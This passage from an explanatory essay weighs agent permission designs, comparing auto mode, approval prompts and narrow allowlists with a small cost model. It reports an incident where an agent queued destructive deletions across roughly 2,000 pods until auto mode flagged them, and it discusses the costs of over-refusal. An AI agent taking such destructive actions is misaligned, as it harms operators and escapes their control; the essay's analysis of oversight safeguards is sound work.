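Agents can also get more work done when they need fewer approvals. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25 percent more pull requests, or proposed code changes, than other users. The robotics company Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that try out improvements overnight, when nobody is awake to approve commands. Fewer prompts may not explain the 25 percent difference, since people who already produce a lot may be quicker to adopt auto mode. More code changes also aren't always more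 useful work.

Strict rules can also fail because people work around them. Anthropic says that permission prompts were pushing engineers at the software company Gusto towards bypassing the checks altogether. A moderate check will usually protect people better than a strict one that they switch off.

### The case for refusing by default

With payments, live systems and private data, the permitted cases are often few, some mistakes are permanent, and attackers have a reason to try evasion. Averages are a poor guide when one action can do enormous damage. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. An operator who had allowed everything could have seen thousands of actions run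 without incident, then lost more in a minute than they had saved by skipping all the approval prompts.

A narrow allowlist also needs less guesswork. If it lets almost nothing harmful through, $m$ is near zero and the term with $p$ and $M$ nearly disappears. The operator then only has to estimate the loss from wrong refusals, which people notice and complain about. This is a great advantage when nobody knows $p$ to within a factor of ten and an attacker can change $m$ overnight. The advantage lasts only while the list stays narrow, and users tend to widen it.

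Refusing too much can also harm people other than the operator, as when banks drop whole groups of customers to protect themselves. If the furniture maker's agent refused every small supplier without a long payment history, the company would hardly notice, but new suppliers would lose business. Sending these suppliers to a person for approval avoids this and costs about $10 each.

An operator with no record to go on can learn more easily by starting with an allowlist for irreversible actions, which blocks anything not listed. When the list blocks a harmless action, the operator can add that case alone, with a limit and an expiry date. An operator who starts by permitting everything may discover a missing rule only after an action has caused damage.
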